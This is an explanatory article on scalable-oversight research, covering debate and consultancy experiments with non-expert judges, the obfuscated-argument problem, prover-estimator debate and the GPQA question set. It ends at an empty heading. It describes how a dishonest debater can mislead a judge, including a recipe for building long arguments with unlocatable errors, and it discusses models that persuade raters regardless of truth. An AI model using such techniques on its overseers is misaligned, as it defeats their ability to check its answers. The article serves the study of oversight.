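# Debate and consultancy experiments with non-expert judges on graduate-level science questions

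## What the experiments ask and the protocols they compare

Debate and consultancy are two ways for a person or a weaker AI model to try to get correct answers from AI systems that know more about the question. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between the answers. In a consultancy, the judge hears from a single AI, which may be arguing for the wrong answer. Researchers test both methods on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not, and count how often the judge is right.

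In a debate, a judge who has never studied organic chemistry might have to decide whether 2-methyl-2-butene or 2-methyl-1-butene is the main product when 2-bromo-2-methylbutane reacts with potassium tert-butoxide. One AI argues for 2-methyl-2-butene and cites Zaitsev's rule, under which reactions of this type tend to give the product with more carbon groups around its double bond because that product is more stable. The other AI answers that the rule holds for small bases, but tert-butoxide is bulky and cannot easily reach an inner hydrogen atom, so it takes one from an exposed end of the molecule and gives 2-methyl-1-butene. A chemist would immediately choose 2-methyl-1-butene, but the judge has to choose between two fluent arguments that both contain real chemistry.

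The difficulty matters because developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, this training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not be. Methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do or check unaided are called scalable oversight.

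### Why a debate might favour the truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate to the field as a training game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Only one agent can win, so each gains from exposing flaws in the other's statements. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

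In one example, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full list of considerations. But if both agents are strong, each has picked the best reply available at every step, so how the line ends is evidence about all the arguments they did not make. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go masters play can learn something about who is better without understanding the moves.

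In a mathematical version of the argument, the human is replaced by an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only the questions in the class P. If one agent may supply evidence x for H to check, the pair can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". With a polynomial number of such turns, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

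For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it, Bob picks again, and they continue until the range holds a single number, which the judge can test. Bob can therefore win whenever Alice's total is false, and only then.

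The theorem assumes perfect play, which can take a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the honest debater in the original framework might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many.

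The 2018 paper also had a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to guess the digit from a handful of pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the debaters picked the six pixels. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the classifier chose among ten digits in the baseline and between two in the debate. In a harder version, the dishonest debater did not have to name a false digit in advance and won if the classifier settled on any wrong digit. The honest debater won 74.4% of those games.

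In the game as first described, both agents may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. The experiments with human and model judges mostly assign one debater the wrong answer instead. Irving and colleagues did the same in their own test, reasoning that if an honest debater beats any liar, training would find the honest strategy.

### The protocols, step by step

Details vary between experiments, but the setup in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is a good template. Each question has two candidate answers, one right and one wrong.

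In direct answering, the baseline, the judge reads the question and the two answers and picks one without help.

In a debate, two copies of an AI model are each assigned a different answer to defend. In each round, they write their arguments at the same time, after reading everything from earlier rounds. Three rounds give each side room to present its case, attack the opponent's case and respond to the opponent's attack. Each argument can be up to 150 words long. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. In the interactive form, the judge may also comment or question either side after each round.

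In a consultancy, one AI receives an answer and tries to persuade the judge that it is correct, while the judge asks probing questions. This lasts three rounds, as in a debate. The consultant may use up to 300 words per argument, so that the judge reads the same amount of text as in a debate. Khan and colleagues also ran a static version, in which another AI model asked the questions and the human judge read the finished transcript.

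Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer matches the answer key. With two answer choices, guessing gives 50%. In some experiments, judges also give a probability for each answer. Michael and colleagues let judges stop whenever they liked and scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at the start scores −1, and a judge who is confident and wrong scores far lower.

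In consultancy, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. This is partly to make the comparison with debate fair. In debate, each answer has an advocate, so the judge learns nothing from an answer having one. If a consultant argued for the right answer 90% of the time, the judge could reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing, and the comparison would mostly measure the consultant's accuracy. The other reason is that consultancy stands in for the worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to persuade its raters whether or not it is right.

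Let c be the share of consultants arguing for the right answer whom the judge believes, and w the share of those arguing for the wrong answer whom the judge believes. If half the consultants argue for the right answer, judge accuracy is ½c + ½(1 − w), or ½ + ½(c − w), so it depends only on the difference between c and w. A judge who believes every consultant has c = 1 and w = 1 and scores exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

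Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. But a consultant's win rate is ½(c + w), and once it passes one half, the judge's accuracy can be at most 150% minus the win rate, so accuracy must fall at very high win rates. The trend line in their plot includes an added point at 100% wins and 50% accuracy, which follows from this arithmetic rather than from observed data. They also found that selecting consultants' arguments for persuasiveness helped the wrong consultants more than the right ones, which the arithmetic does not require.

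A real assistant is not necessarily wrong half the time, so a variant called open consultancy lets the AI argue for the answer it believes is right.

### Sandwiching, and two ways to be weaker than an AI

Any such test needs somebody who knows the truth, but the aim is to supervise AIs that nobody can check. The usual solution is sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned into an experimental design. The experimenters pick a task on which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice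 without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. If they could, by some method that a clinician later confirmed, the same method might still work where no clinician is good enough to confirm it.

When questions are multiple-choice, an answer key can replace the experts, and nearly all the debate experiments use one. Bowman and colleagues did so in a first trial, in which participants simply chatted with an unreliable assistant. They discussed long stories that they had too little time to read and questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Participants with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task, so experimenters have to check. In each of the trial's two groups of five, one person did so well unaided (84%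 on MMLU, against 57% for the others) that the researchers excluded that person's data.

A judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. There is an information gap when the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, and a capability gap when everyone has the same material but the debaters know more or reason better. The judge in the chemistry example faces a capability gap, as would a person supervising an AI scientist. But most early experiments used an information gap, which Irving and colleagues had suggested as a substitute because hardly any systems in 2018 argued better than people.

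Five years later the substitute was still the practical choice, and Khan and colleagues settled on it after trying the alternatives. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, and it did worse on nine of them than it did without debate. They had a weaker model, Anthropic's Claude 2, judge GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU, and Claude 2 did no better than it did alone. They also made informal attempts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts, but the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case. Models trained to be honest often gave up when assigned a wrong answer, which makes the judge's task trivial and the accuracy figure meaningless. Khan and colleagues suspected that the weak judge's reasoning was the bottleneck, and recommended that others try again with the next generation of models,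 particularly on GPQA.

### The reading-comprehension experiments

Researchers could study the information gap using QuALITY, an existing set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. People can answer the questions after reading the whole story, but often not after skimming it.

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, backing each argument with one to three short excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers judged the questions with 90 seconds of access to the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Accuracy was highest among those who saw the excerpts without the arguments. A possible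 reason is that the writers did not respond to each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the one for the wrong answer.

A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested that explanation by adding a round of counter-arguments and giving judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with opening arguments and 72.2% with counter-arguments, a drop that was not statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues left open the possibility that debate might help on highly technical tasks. In both studies, judges had some access to the story and could partly do without the debaters, which makes a null result less surprising.

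Michael and colleagues removed that access, so their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the excerpts the debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters were also people, most of them from New York University's debate team, because the researchers thought skilled humans were a better proxy for future AI than the AI of 2023. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate lost its advantage, with accuracy of 78% compared with 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly, repeating quotations it had already used, and it was also bad at deceiving judges. They chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended the wrong one, whereas human consultants defending the wrong answer misled them 40% of the time.

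The 10-point gain from human debate is statistically significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.04, from 154 debates and 96 consultancies), and the researchers introduced consultancy only partway through collecting data, so the conditions differ somewhat in who took part. Only human debate had a better average probability score (−0.89) than the −1 a judge would get by assigning 50% to each answer. Human consultancy averaged −1.24 because the judges took more rounds and were too often confident in a wrong answer.

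Khan and colleagues built working AI debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debaters could put passages of the story in quotation tags, and a program checked each passage against the text and showed the judge whether it matched.

| Protocol | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
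| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |

These figures shaped what much of the later work expected to find. Both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gap was wide for the models, whose accuracy with a consultant was barely above chance. Judges were also more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one. This is roughly what the 2018 claim predicts. Letting human judges ask questions during debates did not change their accuracy. The human baseline of 60% is slightly less reliable than the other figures because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions, while the main test used 47.

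Even without rebuttal, debate has an advantage over consultancy because the judge hears a case for both answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) controls for this with double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant for each answer. With a single turn per side, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in what the models were trained to do. Judges were still more accurate when they read models trained to debate. In the same single-turn tests, however, judges also became more accurate as the consultants became more skilled, so the harm that Khan and colleagues found from persuasive consultants does not always occur.

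### Why a hidden story is a poor stand-in for expertise

When a judge's only disadvantage is not having read a story, debaters can close the gap by showing the judge the right paragraph, since any competent reader can understand it and see what it implies. Michael and colleagues penalized their judges for extra rounds partly because debaters in an unlimited debate could end up revealing the whole story. They called their setup a "limited notion of expertise gap".

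The verified quotations helped judges a good deal. Model judges did worse when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and kept the arguments, but they did better with the quotations alone than with both. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

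Fiction also avoids the problem of prior beliefs, because judges have no opinions about a story they have not read. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began within five points of 50-50. People do have hunches about science questions, some of them wrong, and Irving and colleagues had worried that judges might weigh an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion. They also worried that a debate could correctly narrow to a single step that the judge still cannot follow because it uses unfamiliar concepts.

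The chemistry judge faces all of these problems. An AI could quote Zaitsev's rule word for word from a textbook, and a program could confirm the quotation, but the rule would support the wrong answer. To see the error, the judge needs to know when the rule stops applying, and an excerpt explaining this would help only if the judge could tell that it fits this reaction. Researchers turned to hard science questions because experiments with stories cannot show whether an opponent can explain such a point to someone without the training.

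## Human debaters arguing physics questions before lay judges

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) compare the problem to that of a layperson paying a physicist for answers. If the layperson pays according to how good an answer looks, the physicist can earn just as much from a lazy or wrong answer as from a careful one. The team wanted debate rules that would lead the layperson to reliably reward the right answer, and hoped developers could later use the same rules to train AI systems.

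This was exploratory work. The team ran some debates, worked out why they had failed, changed the rules and tried again. They published their rules, some example debates and the problems they ran into, but no measurements of judge accuracy. The only accuracy figure in the 2020 report is its target of judges finding the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

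### The people and the questions

At first the debaters wrote free-form messages of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The team meant to compare these workers' accuracy with two baselines, one where the judge answered before reading anything and one where the judge read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline is close to a consultancy without questions.

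They gave up on this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But the debates were still unreliable with intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. They set the target so high because a good judge should be right nearly every time if honest debaters have the built-in advantage that Irving and colleagues predicted. A small statistical gain over a baseline would not show that this advantage exists.

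The debaters were mostly the researchers themselves and contractors, and Barnes sometimes played both sides. Later judges were members of the public hired through Positly, a service that recruits study participants. Many were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team added a screening test that required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but did not already know the physics.

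The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but preferred physics because it makes the judge deal with unfamiliar concepts. They wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument could settle. GPQA later measured this gap between experts and non-experts directly, but here the researchers relied mostly on their own judgement.

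Some promising questions were unusable. For one about a slinky, videos clearly show its counterintuitive behavior, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation, so the debaters could only have argued from the video. Other questions were ambiguous enough that the "wrong" answer was defensible. For these, the team added a person who could decide what the question meant. This person knew no more physics than the judge and did not see the debate.

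### Keeping a debater to one claim

In the free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid the weak part of their case. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater did not want to answer, so they asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Debaters tended to repeat their most persuasive point, and the dishonest debater sometimes framed the whole discussion in a misleading way using claims that were individually true.

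The team's answer was to make each debate narrow to one disputed claim:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater either concedes or challenges the objections they have received.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters argue only about that.
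5. When nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches a set number of rounds, the judge decides who is right in the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

Under these rules, a debater cannot defend a false claim by changing the subject, because the outcome of the whole debate may depend on that claim. The judge can also assume that one debater is completely honest, so clear evidence of a lie is enough to decide the debate. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

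### The iceberg and cross-examination

Narrowing the debate gave the dishonest debater a new opening. The team illustrated this with an iceberg that has a large air bubble inside it and floats in a tub of water. The honest debater says the water level stays the same when the ice melts. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the ice displaces as much water as it will turn into. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

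Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and contains a 200-millilitre air bubble that is entirely below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 900 millilitres of water, 700 due to the ice and 200 due to the air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 millilitres of it are below the surface. The ice alone now displaces as much water as the ice and air did together, so nothing spills.

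The dishonest argument depends on using "the iceberg's displacement" in two ways. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the opponent can say that they meant the ice alone, for which the claim is true. If the honest debater denies that an increase would make the water spill over, the opponent can say that they meant the ice and air together, and an increase in that total would raise the water. No single meaning makes both steps work, but explaining this to a layperson in 250 characters is hard. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters could not do it reliably, and expected the problem to get worse with less familiar concepts.

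Their solution was cross-examination. A debater may put a question to a copy of the opponent taken at the moment when the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy does not know which step will later come under attack, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning. Here the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" includes the air:

- If the copy says that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because more ice under the water does not mean a larger total.
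- If the copy says that it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases, because the air escapes and does not sink with the ice.
- If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge.

A developer can easily copy an AI model at an earlier point in a debate, but Barnes and colleagues needed a workaround for human debaters. If a debater gave an unexpected answer under cross-examination, the players returned to the earlier round and replayed it with that answer fixed. The team also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no numbers. In the mathematical model with perfect play, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential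 time.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes other rule changes that dealt with narrower abuses. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, so the rules let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also keep the debate from finishing by returning to the same question repeatedly, so debaters began to lose a small part of their score when they chose the next topic.

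Barnes and Christiano used a different scoring system for probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, that debater will look more accurate than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The system therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily in the remaining 2% of cases, so debaters score highest on average by giving the honest probability.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

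All these rules depend on the honest debater being able to find the error. Barnes could not find it in one case, when she played both sides of a question about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where.

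Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It is a long and plausible argument that contains an error which the opponent cannot locate. They also found a way to construct such arguments deliberately, which is easiest to see in logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side knows to be true or false, and argues:

- A is true.
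- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two statements would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. The honest debater knows that one is false but can't say which without knowing whether A is true.

The dishonest debater can then defend each statement in the same way, using a new unknown statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 parts, one of which is false. A debate follows only one branch. If the honest debater has to guess which way to go at every split, the debate reaches the false part once in 1,024 times. Otherwise it ends on a true statement, and the dishonest debater wins.

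In physics, the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could do this for all the physics questions they had been studying.

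An opponent's insistence that a long argument contains a mistake somewhere is not enough reason for the judge to distrust it, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step anyone checks appears to hold up. Honest arguments about the physics questions were often long as well. Some that the researchers mapped out already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To favour the honest side on the final claims, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

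Expert knowledge does not necessarily help in a debate before a lay judge. A physicist may trust an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over hundreds of problems. Convincing a layperson requires a different argument, made of small, simple steps, and those instincts may not reveal which step is wrong. The physicist may also find the opponent's approach odd without having a reason that a layperson could check.

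The debaters could instead write out their whole arguments in advance, as a reader of the 2020 post suggested. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was supposed to let people check arguments far longer than that. In complexity theory terms, this restriction would reduce the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, roughly the questions with a proof short enough for a debater to write down and a judge to check.

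It is less clear how common the problem is outside these experiments. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. In 2025, she said it was plausible that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought her general recipe might not work for every claim.

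### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes what the honest debater has to do. One AI, the prover Alice, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator Bob, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on each other, but does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a human to judge.

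Alice wins points from Bob if she is right about the direction of his error and loses points to him if she is wrong. In the last round, the human judges whether she is right. In earlier rounds, the protocol determines this by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply.

Suppose Alice divides a false argument into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where it is true and loses 0.9 in the other. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says that 90% is too high. Hiding the error no longer helps her, because she can't gain from Bob's uncertainty unless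 she knows where the error is.

If Alice is honest and Bob denies a true claim, Bob will eventually have to contradict either his earlier estimates or the human judge. Alice can predict the direction of the contradiction and gain points from it. The points at stake grow each round, so this gain outweighs anything she lost earlier.

For this to work, Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies support a drug. If two thirds do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

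The theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times that the debaters divide a claim:

- An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her expected reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are obfuscated or unstable.

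Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the extra amount is manageable as long as each claim has only a few subclaims, since it grows roughly eightfold with each additional one. The guarantee holds on average, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

The protocol's weak point is stability. In an argument where all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false. With three rounds of division, the guaranteed reward is then only 1/10,000, compared with 1/256 when ρ is 4, and the protocol loses its main advantage over checking steps at random. Alice may be unable to win with a true answer, although the protocol still does not reward her for false ones.

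This matters for the physics debates, where even honest arguments tended to depend on many steps all being right. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the formal work but replied that she did not think it solved her original examples. The difficulty was to reject arguments that might be obfuscated without also rejecting good ones, since nobody had doubted that a judge could stay safe by rejecting every suspect argument. She would like a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would be able to find an error if there was one. Irving had agreed with her earlier comment that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide a question into parts. He told another reader that the two debaters need to know much the same things, because a much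 stronger model may be able to steer an argument in ways the weaker one cannot answer.

The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision with three additional authors corrects the error. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so developers could not run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

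One attempt at such training has failed so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as both prover and estimator on questions about the QuALITY stories. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy did not clearly improve from around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments directly. The models struggled even to divide a claim into sensible parts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how more capable models would do.

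In the 2025 exchange, Irving said that the experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges almost always reach the right answer. She argued that testing only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline requires many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap and shallow ones.

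## GPQA: science questions that skilled non-experts get wrong

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Researchers at New York University (NYU) released it in 2023. The questions are called "Google-proof" because capable people from other fields usually get them wrong, even with half an hour and a search engine. The NYU researchers paid people to attempt the questions and recorded who got them right, whereas Barnes and colleagues had relied on their own sense of what would fool a judge.

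### Why debate researchers wanted harder questions

David Rein, the first author, said in a 2026 interview that thinking about scalable oversight was a major reason for making GPQA. The Transcript Desk published the interview as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*.

Samuel Bowman, another GPQA author, made the case for such questions in the slides for a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. After many months of debate experiments on the QuALITY stories, he thought there might not be much easy improvement left in judge accuracy. He wanted a setting in which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters", without hiding a story from them. If such a judge fails without help, they probably lack expertise, since they reason well, take enough time and can search the web.

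In 2023, AI models were not yet capable enough to debate such questions well. GPT-4 with web search scored 39% on GPQA, according to Bowman's slides, and he expected full demonstrations with AI debaters to require better models. Khan and colleagues had the same problem when they tried GPQA informally.

### Writing and checking the questions

In an undated post about errors in the dataset, Rein's NYU page describes how the team produced the questions. Combined with Bowman's slides, it gives this sequence:

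1. A writer with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry writes a question and marks one option as correct.
2. Another expert in the same area answers it and comments on it.
3. The writer revises the question.
4. A second expert answers the revised version.
5. Three non-experts, who are scientists from other fields, try to answer it with unrestricted access to the web.

Testing each question on both other experts and outsiders helps catch two kinds of bad question. Outsiders may get a question wrong only because it is ambiguous or its marked answer is false, but then other experts will tend to get it wrong too. A question that every expert gets right may still be too easy, because outsiders may find the answer online.

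The writer revised each question only once, after the first expert's review. Any fault the second expert found stayed in the text, though it could still keep the question out of the stricter subset described below.

The non-experts' failures are evidence of the questions' difficulty only if those people really tried. Rein's team paid almost $100 an hour on average and offered the non-experts large bonuses for correct answers. The non-experts spent over 35 minutes per question on average, which Rein attributes to their own interest as well as the money.

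Paying writers a bonus for difficulty alone would encourage bad questions. An earlier NYU project with some of the same researchers had dealt with this when it built *QuALITY* (2021), the set of story questions. Writers received feedback from two separate checks and earned bonuses according to how many of their questions met the team's criteria for being hard. This encouraged questions that were difficult but still unambiguous and answerable.

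GPQA was expensive for its size. Rein puts the cost at about $120,000, not counting his own salary. He estimates that each question took roughly two hours of work, or about $200, with 30 minutes for writing, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of three non-expert checks. He adds that the people with the most expertise already have good jobs and are hard to recruit at any price, so the project depended partly on their interest in testing AI.

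### The gap between experts and outsiders

Across all the questions Rein's team collected, including those it later filtered out, experts who had not written the question chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The team read the experts' comments on the other 35% and found that in a quarter of these cases, the expert admitted to a mistake or described making one. Counting those answers as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

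Non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), while guessing among four options would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, someone who knows 12% of the answers will score 34%, because a quarter of the guesses on the other 88% will be right. By the same calculation, the experts' score of 65% would mean they knew about 53% of the answers, more than four times as many as the non-experts. This is only approximate, because real people also rule out some options and are misled by others.

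The non-experts could not make up for their lack of expertise, even though they could look up anything and spent more than twice as long on a question as Rein's breakdown allows for an expert check.

The experts' accuracy of 65% is also low. Rein points out that two specialists in the same subfield can know different things, so some of their wrong answers are ordinary mistakes on good questions. Even a judge with a PhD in the right subject would therefore be an unreliable supervisor on these questions, at least when working alone at this speed.

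### What an outsider is missing

Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for software that runs the test on AI models, includes a physics example. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The question is which of four energy differences would let someone clearly tell the two states apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV).

The energy of a short-lived state is spread over a range about as wide as ħ divided by the state's lifetime, where ħ is a constant of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV-seconds. The first state's range is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV wide, and the second's is a tenth of that. The ranges overlap unless the two energies differ by more than the wider range, and 10⁻⁴ eV is the only option large enough.

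A physicist sees the word "lifetime" and thinks of the width of an energy level. A biologist could find the formula relating the two online in a minute, but would first have to realize that the question requires it.

In a debate, an AI defending 10⁻⁸ eV could argue that repeating a measurement thousands of times and averaging the results gives as much precision as anyone needs. This works in much of science. The other AI could reply that the spread comes from the states themselves, not the instrument, so averaging locates the middle of each range more precisely but leaves the ranges overlapping. A judge who has never studied quantum mechanics has little basis for choosing between these arguments.

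But the honest debater has a better argument, which the judge can check without knowing any physics. A larger difference is always easier to see than a smaller one, so if 10⁻⁸ eV were enough, 10⁻⁴ eV would be enough too. Since only one option can be right, it must be the largest. Inspect Evals draws on a subset of questions that most of the non-experts got wrong, so most of the non-experts who tried this one apparently missed the shortcut, which a debater could have pointed out to them.

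Not every question has such a shortcut. According to Bowman's slides, the questions generally depend on difficult concepts and on "tradecraft" that people do not usually write down. Knowing when Zaitsev's rule fails is an example. Bowman also wanted judges to be able to check the evidence in a debate. That is hard when the answer depends on a specialist's unwritten habit, because debaters have no passage to quote. He ends his slides by asking what happens if even the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge.

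From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* objects that the questions test specialized knowledge and information retrieval, and that people misread the scores as a measure of reasoning. This is a reasonable complaint about using GPQA to rank AI models. It matters less when GPQA is used to test oversight, because the researchers wanted to study supervisors who lack specialized knowledge. But whether the questions test knowledge or reasoning does affect how hard the debaters' job is. A debater can simply state a missing fact, leaving the judge to decide only whether to believe it, but has much more to explain if the judge doesn't know how to reason about the field.

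### The Diamond subset

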